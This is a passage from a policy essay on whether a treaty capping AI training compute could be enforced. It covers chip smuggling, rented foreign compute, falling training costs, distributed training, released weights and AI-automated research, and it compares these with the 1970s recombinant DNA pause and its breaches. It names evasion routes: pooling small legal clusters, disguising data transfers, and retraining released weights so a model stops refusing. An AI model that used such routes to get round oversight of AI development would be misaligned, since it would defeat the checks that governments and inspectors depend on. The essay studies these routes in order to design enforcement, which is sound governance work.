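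This is a poor record by the standard of a ban. Someone who gathered a sixth of the smuggled chips in one place could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Most known buyers ordered far fewer. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would need 26 years to finish that run. But they could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so smuggling becomes a more serious problem as a treaty's limit gets lower.

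Late detection is also less useful under a ban. Epoch AI's researchers note that investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments, which helps explain why the researchers assumed a fairly high detection rate. But if the chips had already been used to train a forbidden model, finding them would not recover the model.

Tracking chips is still harder under export controls than it would be under a treaty that China had signed. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise for customers, and Chinese police have no reason to help. The United States has also lacked any general way of checking where a chip is after its sale. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in location checks to fill that gap. Under a treaty, Chinese and American officials would be looking for the same hidden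 chips. The smuggling record is much better evidence about a ban that China opposed, or signed and secretly meant to break, than about one it meant to keep.

### Chips rented from abroad

A Chinese company can use chips in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

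American export controls did not generally forbid such arrangements. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The policy dated from a time when cloud computing was new. For years it left a wide gap in controls meant to limit what China could do with the chips, because a company that could not import 10,000 chips could still rent them.

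In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It took effect on the 19th. Suppliers of AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, in one data centre or across several that share their work. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

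Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. A customer just below that threshold would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 38 days for one of 10^24. The American rule could therefore obstruct the largest runs while still allowing many that the MIRI treaty would prohibit.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so nobody can yet say how well the rule works. Its success will depend largely on how carefully the data centres check who their customers are. Ansari thinks a single cloud company could do this without much technical difficulty, but he expects trouble when customers use several companies or countries, because no single provider sees the whole job.

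#### What the controls did to Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones, and the controls are one reason. MUFG cites an analysis that found US developers made about 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years, close to the American share of new computing power. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for twenty of the 29-day runs at once if someone pooled them. A policy that leaves a rival with a tenth of the world's computing power can slow it down, but a ban would have to restrict its supply far more.

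Both governments have also kept changing what is legal. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. Nvidia made about 250,000 for Chinese customers by early March, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. By late November, Reuters had reported that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the same approval, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 (both figures cited in Crawford, *Where Are the Chips Now?*, 2026). Ten thousand H200s would be enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

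Some of China's shortage is thus Beijing's own choice, not the result of American enforcement. The Hong Kong stockpile also shows that a government can hold up a very large number of chips at its border if it wants to. A treaty would need both governments to want that at the same time.

### Orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are biology's nearest chokepoint, though they are not equivalent to a 70-megawatt data centre. Before they existed, anyone who wanted a dangerous organism's DNA had to obtain the organism or a sample of its genetic material, which laboratories keep under guard. Now a customer can send a file containing the sequence and receive the DNA. *The Biorisk Question*, by the biotechnology company Asimov, reports that much of the industry has responded by comparing orders with dangerous sequences, refusing some of them and notifying the police where appropriate.

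DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. In October 2023 President Biden ordered wider screening, in the same executive order that made AI developers report very large training runs. The screening requirement worked through federal grants, although Asimov describes it as a requirement on every supplier. Researchers with federal money were supposed to buy only from companies that screened, but privately funded customers could still buy from others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules that came from it.

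DNA screening has never covered every supplier. In Asimov's words, "large swaths" of the industry screen orders. At least a dozen companies sell DNA, and laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make it. A law covering every source would have to reach more businesses, in more countries, than one covering the leading AI chips.

DNA screening has a major advantage over chip controls because a DNA order reveals something about its purpose. A DNA company can see whether a customer wants a gene for insulin or for a toxin, whereas a chip company learns how many chips a customer wants but not what they will compute. Chip controls are therefore good at detecting large projects whatever their aim, while DNA screening is good at detecting small ones if the danger is recognisable.

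Biologists sometimes need scale too. In 2015 a group at Stanford engineered yeast to make opioids, but the yield was so low that a single dose of the painkiller Vicodin would have taken thousands of litres of yeast. Anyone hoping to sell the drug would have needed a factory. But someone making a dangerous organism that spreads by itself may need only a small amount.

### Which field leaves the larger trace

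The answer changes as a project moves from an idea to a working product:

| Stage | Trace in AI | Trace in biology | Larger trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working out an idea | Notes and conversations | Notes and conversations | Neither |
| First experiments | One server, owned or rented | A laboratory, living material and often a DNA order | Biology |
| Building the most advanced version | Tens of thousands of chips and a power supply to match | Often still one laboratory | AI, by far |
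| Copying it | A file of about a terabyte | A living sample and someone able to grow it | Biology |
| Using it on a small scale | A few chips | A clinic, a farm or another laboratory | Usually biology |
| Serving millions of people | Large data centres | Factories and clinics | Both are easy to see |

A ban on AI would work best at the third stage, when developers are most visible and the forbidden model doesn't yet exist. Biologists can complete that stage in an ordinary laboratory, but regulators have another chance to stop them when they want to treat patients or sell a product. A government that misses an AI training run may not get another chance. The advantage of acting at the third stage also depends on training still needing so many chips in one place. Better algorithms and distributed training (training one model across many separate sites) could change that.

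## How long control of computing power would last

A compute threshold restrains AI only while a dangerous model takes more computing power than anyone can gather unnoticed. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and judges how hard each would be to undo. Five of them matter most for a threshold:

| Development | How it weakens a threshold | Could governments reverse it? |
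| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper training | Developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute than the rule allows | Almost impossible |
| Distributed training | Many small sites, each of them legal, complete a forbidden run together | Difficult |
| Chips that have already spread | Monitors cannot find enough of them | Difficult |
| Released weights | People run and adapt a dangerous model without having to train one | Almost impossible |
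| AI that does research | Copies of a model keep finding cheaper methods | Almost impossible |

Barnett calls four of the 15 reversible: rivals learning to fool the monitoring hardware, AI companies gaining political influence, states refusing inspections, and governments failing to punish violators. Better equipment or a change of policy could fix any of these. Those he calls almost impossible to reverse all leave behind a method people know or a file they can copy. Joy had the same worry in 2000.

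Governments cannot make researchers forget how to train a model with less computing power, but they might delay the next such advance by years. How long a threshold lasts therefore depends mainly on how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls.

### The arithmetic of cheaper training

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed ability falls r-fold each year. The time it takes to fall from one amount to a lower one is

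years = ln(starting compute ÷ final compute) ÷ ln(r)

If an ability requires 10^26 FLOP today, a hundredfold reduction would bring the requirement down to 10^24, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. After a 100,000-fold reduction, to 10^21, eight H100s could produce the ability in less than four days, and nobody knows how to find every group of eight chips.

Estimates of r range from 3 to 60, according to Barnett. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared how well language models of the previous decade predicted standard texts. The high end comes from a 2025 post by Scher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a middle estimate of about 6. It places models and tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

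The lowest figure comes from very small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

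| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | About 7 | About 18 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold | Scher's 2025 post | 1.1 | 2.8 |

At the sixfold rate, the ability would reach the eight-chip level in 2033. Ansari cites an estimate that enough chips with secure built-in monitoring could be in use by about then if work on them began now. At the 60-fold rate, those chips would arrive years too late.

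The 60-fold rate probably does not apply to superintelligence. It measures what Scher calls "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an ability somebody has already shown. Those developers can read the leader's papers and train on its model's answers. They would have no such help with an ability that nobody had reached before a ban began. The rate is more useful for judging how soon someone could reproduce today's best models with little compute.

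The slower rates may also be too high, because researchers measured them while training runs were growing, and some new methods save more computation in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the better model, so the new methods appear to give a 3.3-fold saving. At the original size of 10^25 FLOP, the saving might be only 2.5-fold.

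A ban would hold runs at a fixed size, so the smaller saving applies. In this example, the fall to 10^21 would take 12.6 years instead of 9.6. Davidson thinks the real correction is slight if companies measure their progress every few months, as he expects they do. The correction could be larger for estimates that span a decade of growing runs. Patel and Han's low figure fits this explanation, although they also used fairly easy tests, which may not show all the gains from newer methods.

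The formula also assumes that r stays constant, but progress in AI has not been steady. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A research ban would slow progress if it drove most people out of the field. Nobody knows whether another 100,000-fold reduction in computation is possible. A given ability must require some minimum amount of computation, but no one has worked out what it is.

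### New figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the data for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

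This does not make r seven times higher, because a developer can lower the loss by using more compute as well as by finding better methods, and only better methods weaken a threshold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the change is a measurement error but cautions that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code and may not have corrected for a change in how they split text into tokens.

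The loss is also a poor guide to ability. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR itself has been trying to explain why two indices of ability show no break like the one in the loss data. The OpenAI data are therefore good evidence that the company's base models improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how fast training is getting cheaper.

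Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that the company also warned that developers under a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods. They could do the same under a compute threshold without a research ban.

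Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended 10^25, although it expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

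On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. The news is bad for a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would already miss some leading models, but less serious for the MIRI treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower. If an ability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, then at the sixfold rate the compute it requires will fall to any given lower level about eight months sooner.

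Development can also be expensive even when the final training run is cheap. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, which a secret project could do without, but some pays for the experiments that make the final run efficient.

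### Can people develop new methods on a few chips?

According to an analysis that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. People could therefore continue a good deal of research on clusters that a ban did not cover.

Scher counters this with a finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that how much several of the most important innovations help depends on the size of the training run. Davidson gives the example of the mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In his made-up figures, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher with eight chips would see the smaller gain and might drop the idea.

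Both findings can be true if most ideas that take little computing power to test are minor. In that case, hidden researchers would keep finding small improvements but would often miss the large ones, and r would fall without reaching 1.

An open project called Marin, which began at Stanford, provides some evidence that small experiments can reveal more than this. In August it started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team's scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs, can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. Before the main run, the team trained four sizes of smaller model, using about 1% of the final compute, and corrected a sign of instability that appeared in those runs. The main run will take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP,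 according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). One percent of that is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in seven weeks.

But the team was predicting how one recipe would behave. Someone testing which of 20 new ideas work at scale might need 20 such sets of small models. Marin's experience also shows why calculations cannot replace large tests. In an earlier model, switching to a mixture of experts should in theory have made training 6.7 times as fast, but on the team's chips it was 3.6 times as fast.

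The Marin project has ten full-time staff and is training on 792 chips (11 systems of 72 each), yet its run will exceed MIRI's limit by a factor of 2.7. It also publishes its data, code and failed experiments as it goes. Enforcing a treaty with a limit this low would require finding and stopping many groups of this size, not just the handful of companies that train frontier models.

### Training across many small sites

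A treaty that lets people keep small clusters also depends on those clusters being unable to train a model together. Ordinary training requires very fast connections because the chips combine their corrections to the model after every batch of text. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection.

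Distributed training reduces how often the sites have to communicate. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes, and all start again from the result. A 19-minute transfer every few hundred steps is tolerable, and developers can shorten it by compressing the data. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements to these methods.

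The largest model reported to have been trained over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Lidin and colleagues described in 2026. Its contributors did not have to trust each other. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect had trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That training run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute. Training a model of Covenant's size on the same amount of text would take 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half of MIRI's limit and less than half a percent of 10^26.

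Reaching 10^26 operations this way would take a large conspiracy. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 500 years at 40% of peak speed. To finish in a year, 500 owners of such clusters would have to cooperate, even if their slow connections did not slow the training. A run of 10^24 would need only five owners for a year. Five people can keep a secret much more easily than 500, so distributed training threatens a low limit more than a high one.

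A government could do this with fewer, larger sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that it might combine data centres of about 5,000 chips each, 20 of which could complete 10^26 FLOP in a month. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. This could work because each site normally has to hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight, its correction and some running averages. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of 16 H100s. A model of Marin's size would need 8.6 terabytes, so a legal cluster could not help train it unless the model were split between sites, which would then have to exchange data constantly. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for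 suspicious transfers, though he expects that skilled violators could disguise them.

### Models that people can already download

Kapoor and Narayanan observed that open-weight models follow the best closed ones by months. A government that waits until a closed model shows a dangerous ability may therefore have only months before people can download something similar. Most legislatures take longer than that to pass a law, and negotiating a treaty takes longer still.

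People can also improve a model after its release. GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but very different abilities, which suggests how much further training can add to a base model. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on such training would be hard to enforce, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in six months. Users can also get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each problem, which takes no training compute. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if these longer runs made a model dangerous, unless the runs needed so many chips that only monitored sites could do them.

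The developer of a closed model cannot prove that it has deleted the model. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved files, and a dishonest developer could take one before inspectors arrived. Barnett says that nobody has solved this problem. Sanders and Casar propose that officials supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but those officials could only confirm that the copies they knew about were gone.

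### When AI does the research

A research ban relies on people's fear of prison, which AI systems don't have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that these systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Scher notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

One server could replace a sizeable laboratory staff. A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a server with eight H100s could generate at most about 16,000 tokens a second. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, the server could run around 300 of them. The real number would be lower because the chips also spend time moving data in and out of memory.

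A large AI project may need very few people. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil used AI agents to build a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion weights in three and a half months. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust. If a secret project needed only one researcher, hardly anyone would be in a position to report it.

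An automated research project would still need chips. Mirendil says the work cost less than $10 million, which would pay for at most five million H100-hours at $2 each, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A run close to that size would be well above MIRI's limit, and the company renting out the chips could report it. Automation has reduced the size of the research team much faster than the size of the data centre.

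It is also unclear how much AI has sped up research so far. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, argues that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both accelerations may simply reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Many people attribute Anthropic's to coding agents, but agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. This is a reasonable doubt about the past, but it is weak evidence about agents that can already do most of the work on a project like Mirendil's.

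The effect on a ban would depend on what limits progress. Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. If compute is the main constraint, 300 hidden agents would soon run out of it for testing their ideas, because they and their experiments would share eight chips. Controls on chips would then keep working even after controls on researchers had failed. If good ideas are the main constraint, the agents could keep reducing the compute needed for training as though the ban did not exist.

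Automation would also help inspectors in one way, because constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. This could work while a model stays on its developer's computers, but once its weights are public, anyone with the file and a modest number of chips can train the model to stop refusing.

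## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982: a pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. People cite this pause to AI researchers more often than any other. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, and the pause needed no inspectors, chip registers or prison sentences.

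Berg had already given up an experiment of his own. He had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

Very few people could do such work then, because it took several enzymes and great skill. That changed in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined DNA from two bacteria using a single cutting enzyme. They inserted the new piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into E. coli. Whenever the bacterium multiplied, it copied the new gene too. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair, quotes Berg saying that this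 "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began phoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the hazards at all.

### What the letter asked scientists to stop

Berg and his co-signatories wanted scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For a third kind, which put animal genes into bacteria, they advised only caution. They kept the pause narrow partly so that other scientists would observe it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, Katja Grace (2015) quotes one of the signatories, David Baltimore, who explained that the arguments against the third kind were vaguer and that he thought colleagues would be less likely to accept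 the letter if it pressed those arguments.

Baltimore set aside his own plans to use the technique on polio. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Robert Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, found no known violation during the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this does not prove that everyone complied, but they probably did. Gossip among scientists exposed breaches of the later rules within months, and no similar story about the pause has surfaced in fifty years.

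### The Asilomar meeting and the rules that followed

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar. The organisers invited about 150 people, including 60 from outside the United States and 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda and limited the discussion to accidents.

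For three days the scientists could not agree on how dangerous the work was. On the last evening, lawyers explained that researchers might be personally liable if someone got hurt, and that the Department of Labor could inspect their laboratories. Many of the scientists found this more frightening than the biological risks. The organisers wrote recommendations overnight, and nearly everyone voted for them the next morning. After a pause of about seven months, most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those with higher estimated risk, but scientists would continue to defer a few of the most dangerous.

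The day after the meeting, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the recommendations as interim rules. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which required two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium and its plasmid until at most one cell in 100 million could maintain the new gene outside laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests, including in animals, to confirm this. To clone a rat gene, for example, a scientist needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 combination of bacterium and plasmid.

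The NIH's director had to certify each new combination before anyone used it at EK2. Each university had a committee that checked laboratories and training and vouched for them to the NIH every year. The scientist in charge of a project had to report any accident or problem in writing.

Legally, these rules were only a condition of grants, and the penalty for breaking them was losing the money. That penalty was severe in the 1970s, because a biologist who lost an NIH grant for a breach would have struggled to find other funding. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funding, and two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, insisted on the same rules.

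Maxine Singer said in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977) that precautions had begun in every country capable of recombinant DNA experiments, although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

### Companies, cities and Congress

A company that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the law Congress was preparing would probably extend to industrial laboratories. Congress passed none of the 16 bills that members had introduced by 1978. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have had a national commission license laboratories.

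Companies mostly followed the rules anyway. Berg told Grace that they did so more faithfully than almost any university. Neighbours would have picketed their factories after a scandal, and the companies could afford better safety equipment. From about 1980, companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee. The rules allowed them to make and sell their products, so obeying was a fairly small burden. A company told to abandon its main product would have had much more reason to refuse.

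Cities could add their own rules. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Two weeks later it imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the moratorium lasted about seven months. Cambridge then wrote the NIH's rules into local law. Several other places considered restrictions, and Berg travelled the country trying to dissuade them.

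### The breach at San Francisco

In 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, because bacteria that carried the human gene might produce the hormone for people with diabetes. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert led a rival one at Harvard. Both groups started with the rat gene. The UCSF researchers wanted to use a plasmid called pBR322, which two of Boyer's colleagues had designed, because it was easier to work with than the plasmids the NIH had certified. Axel Ullrich, a young German scientist who had been in the United States for six months, did the experiment.

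| Date in 1977 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 15–17 January | The NIH committee approves pBR322 provisionally but wants more data before the director certifies it. Ullrich hears by telephone that the plasmid is "approved", and begins |
| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn that the NIH has not certified it. They make no new clones (bacteria carrying the inserted gene) but go on growing and examining the ones they have |
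| 1 March | An NIH official tells Goodman that nobody may use pBR322 yet |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the insulin gene |
| 16–19 March | In an informal telephone call, Rutter and an NIH deputy director decide against a formal report |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the clones, according to the university's later report |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9 |
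| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper to the journal Science, which says that the group used pMB9 |
| 23 May | The university announces the result at a press conference |
| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322 |

In May the chairman of the university's safety committee heard rumours through a technician in Rutter's laboratory, but the committee did not learn enough to recognise a violation. On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for Science, telephoned the NIH office that ran the guidelines. Its director had apparently not heard of the matter before. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. A few days later, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly under the rules when the Harvard group was taking much longer.

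A Senate subcommittee held hearings in November on whether the government should regulate all recombinant DNA research, including research the NIH did not fund. Rutter testified that commercial interests had not prompted the use of pBR322 and that the university's patent application did not rely on that work. Inquiries by the university and the NIH ended without punishment.

Much more came out 18 years later, after the university sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. Cook-Deegan reprints part of the trial judge's 1995 ruling. The judge accepted that the breach might have begun as a mistake, but found that the researchers had knowingly continued it after 4 February. They had also kept the purified DNA from the destroyed bacteria. Rutter and Goodman had recorded their decision to keep it in identical registered letters to each other. At the trial both said they had destroyed the DNA, but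 the judge did not believe them.

The judge also found that data in the Science paper and the patent application had come from pBR322. Gilbert, Lilly's expert witness on this point, headed the rival team, but Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that one of the matching sequences was very unlikely to have arisen twice by chance. Goodman had begun talking to Lilly on 9 March and to Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, on 12 March. In his notes of a later call to Genentech, he wrote "Lay low. Not approved." The judge concluded that Rutter had not been candid with the senators.

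The judge therefore refused to enforce the patent from the rat insulin work. Alan Lourie (1997) reversed that part of the ruling on appeal in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, because a patent examiner would not have cared whether the researchers had followed the NIH's safety rules. The university still lost the case for other reasons.

The experiment endangered nobody, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmids already in use, but it is much more worrying as a test of self-regulation. Almost six months passed between the committee's provisional approval and the director's certificate, while the laboratories were competing day by day. When the researchers realised their mistake, they had a discovery worth money and fame, and the people who knew about the breach were their colleagues. They also had a less selfish reason to keep quiet, since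 one member's confession may harm everyone in a profession that polices itself to avoid legislation. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach in the spring of 1977, when Congress was writing its bills, might have led to a strict law for the whole field.

### Martin Cline

In July 1980 Martin Cline, who chaired a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to treat two young women with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by adding genes to their cells. He treated one in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. UCLA's ethics committee had been considering a similar proposal for 14 months and rejected it just after he finished in Naples.

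Cline used recombinant DNA after telling the hospital in Israel and both patients that he would not. American rules covered the experiments even though they took place abroad, because federal grants had paid for the DNA and UCLA had agreed to federal rules on human research. Rumours spread among specialists in blood diseases, and an NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. The Los Angeles Times published the story in October.

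Cline resigned as chairman, and the NIH cancelled several of his grants. For three years he had to attach its report on his conduct to any application for NIH money. A funder can impose such a penalty without a trial, even on a scientist who goes abroad. But the penalties were uneven. The UCSF group received no official penalty, while Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who publicly mocked the rules but obeyed them, had his recombinant DNA grants suspended for five months over a missing form. The penalties also came only after the work was done. Cline knew the rules and went ahead, and if his work had started an epidemic, taking away his grants would not have stopped it.

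### Why the rules became looser

In a new letter that he drafted in February 1978 but never published, Berg wrote that more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had given no sign of harm to people or the environment. Other scientists had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than people had feared. By the end of 1978 the NIH had loosened its rules, especially for work with E. coli, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

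Distillations says the guidelines became voluntary the following year. But LeRoy Walters, who sat on the NIH committee, writes in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, that some Asilomar organisers only proposed a voluntary code. According to Walters, Fredrickson instead relaxed the rules further and kept the committee. Walters is probably right, because Grace quotes a 2010 account in which following the guidelines is still a condition of NIH funding. By about 1982 universities handled what little oversight remained.

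Money also helped change minds. Berg came to believe that Congress lost interest in prohibition mainly because investors were drawn to Genentech. By then bacteria had begun to make human proteins, and the company's share price doubled on its first day of trading in October 1980. The historian Doogab Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s, complaints about how regulation and patents affected competition increasingly overshadowed concern about safety. The safety evidence would have justified looser rules anyway, so we cannot tell from this case whether restraint would have survived if the danger had been real and the profits just as large.

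### How far the pause worked

Grace concludes that the scientists achieved their immediate aims. People observed the pause, those at the meeting agreed on rules, and nearly everyone followed them. There was probably no disaster to prevent. Walters thinks the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Grace also asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose that an organism escapes from a laboratory every month, and better precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, there will be half as many outbreaks, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers thought. The geneticist George Church told Grace that in recent experiments they survived by feeding on the remains of ordinary E. coli.

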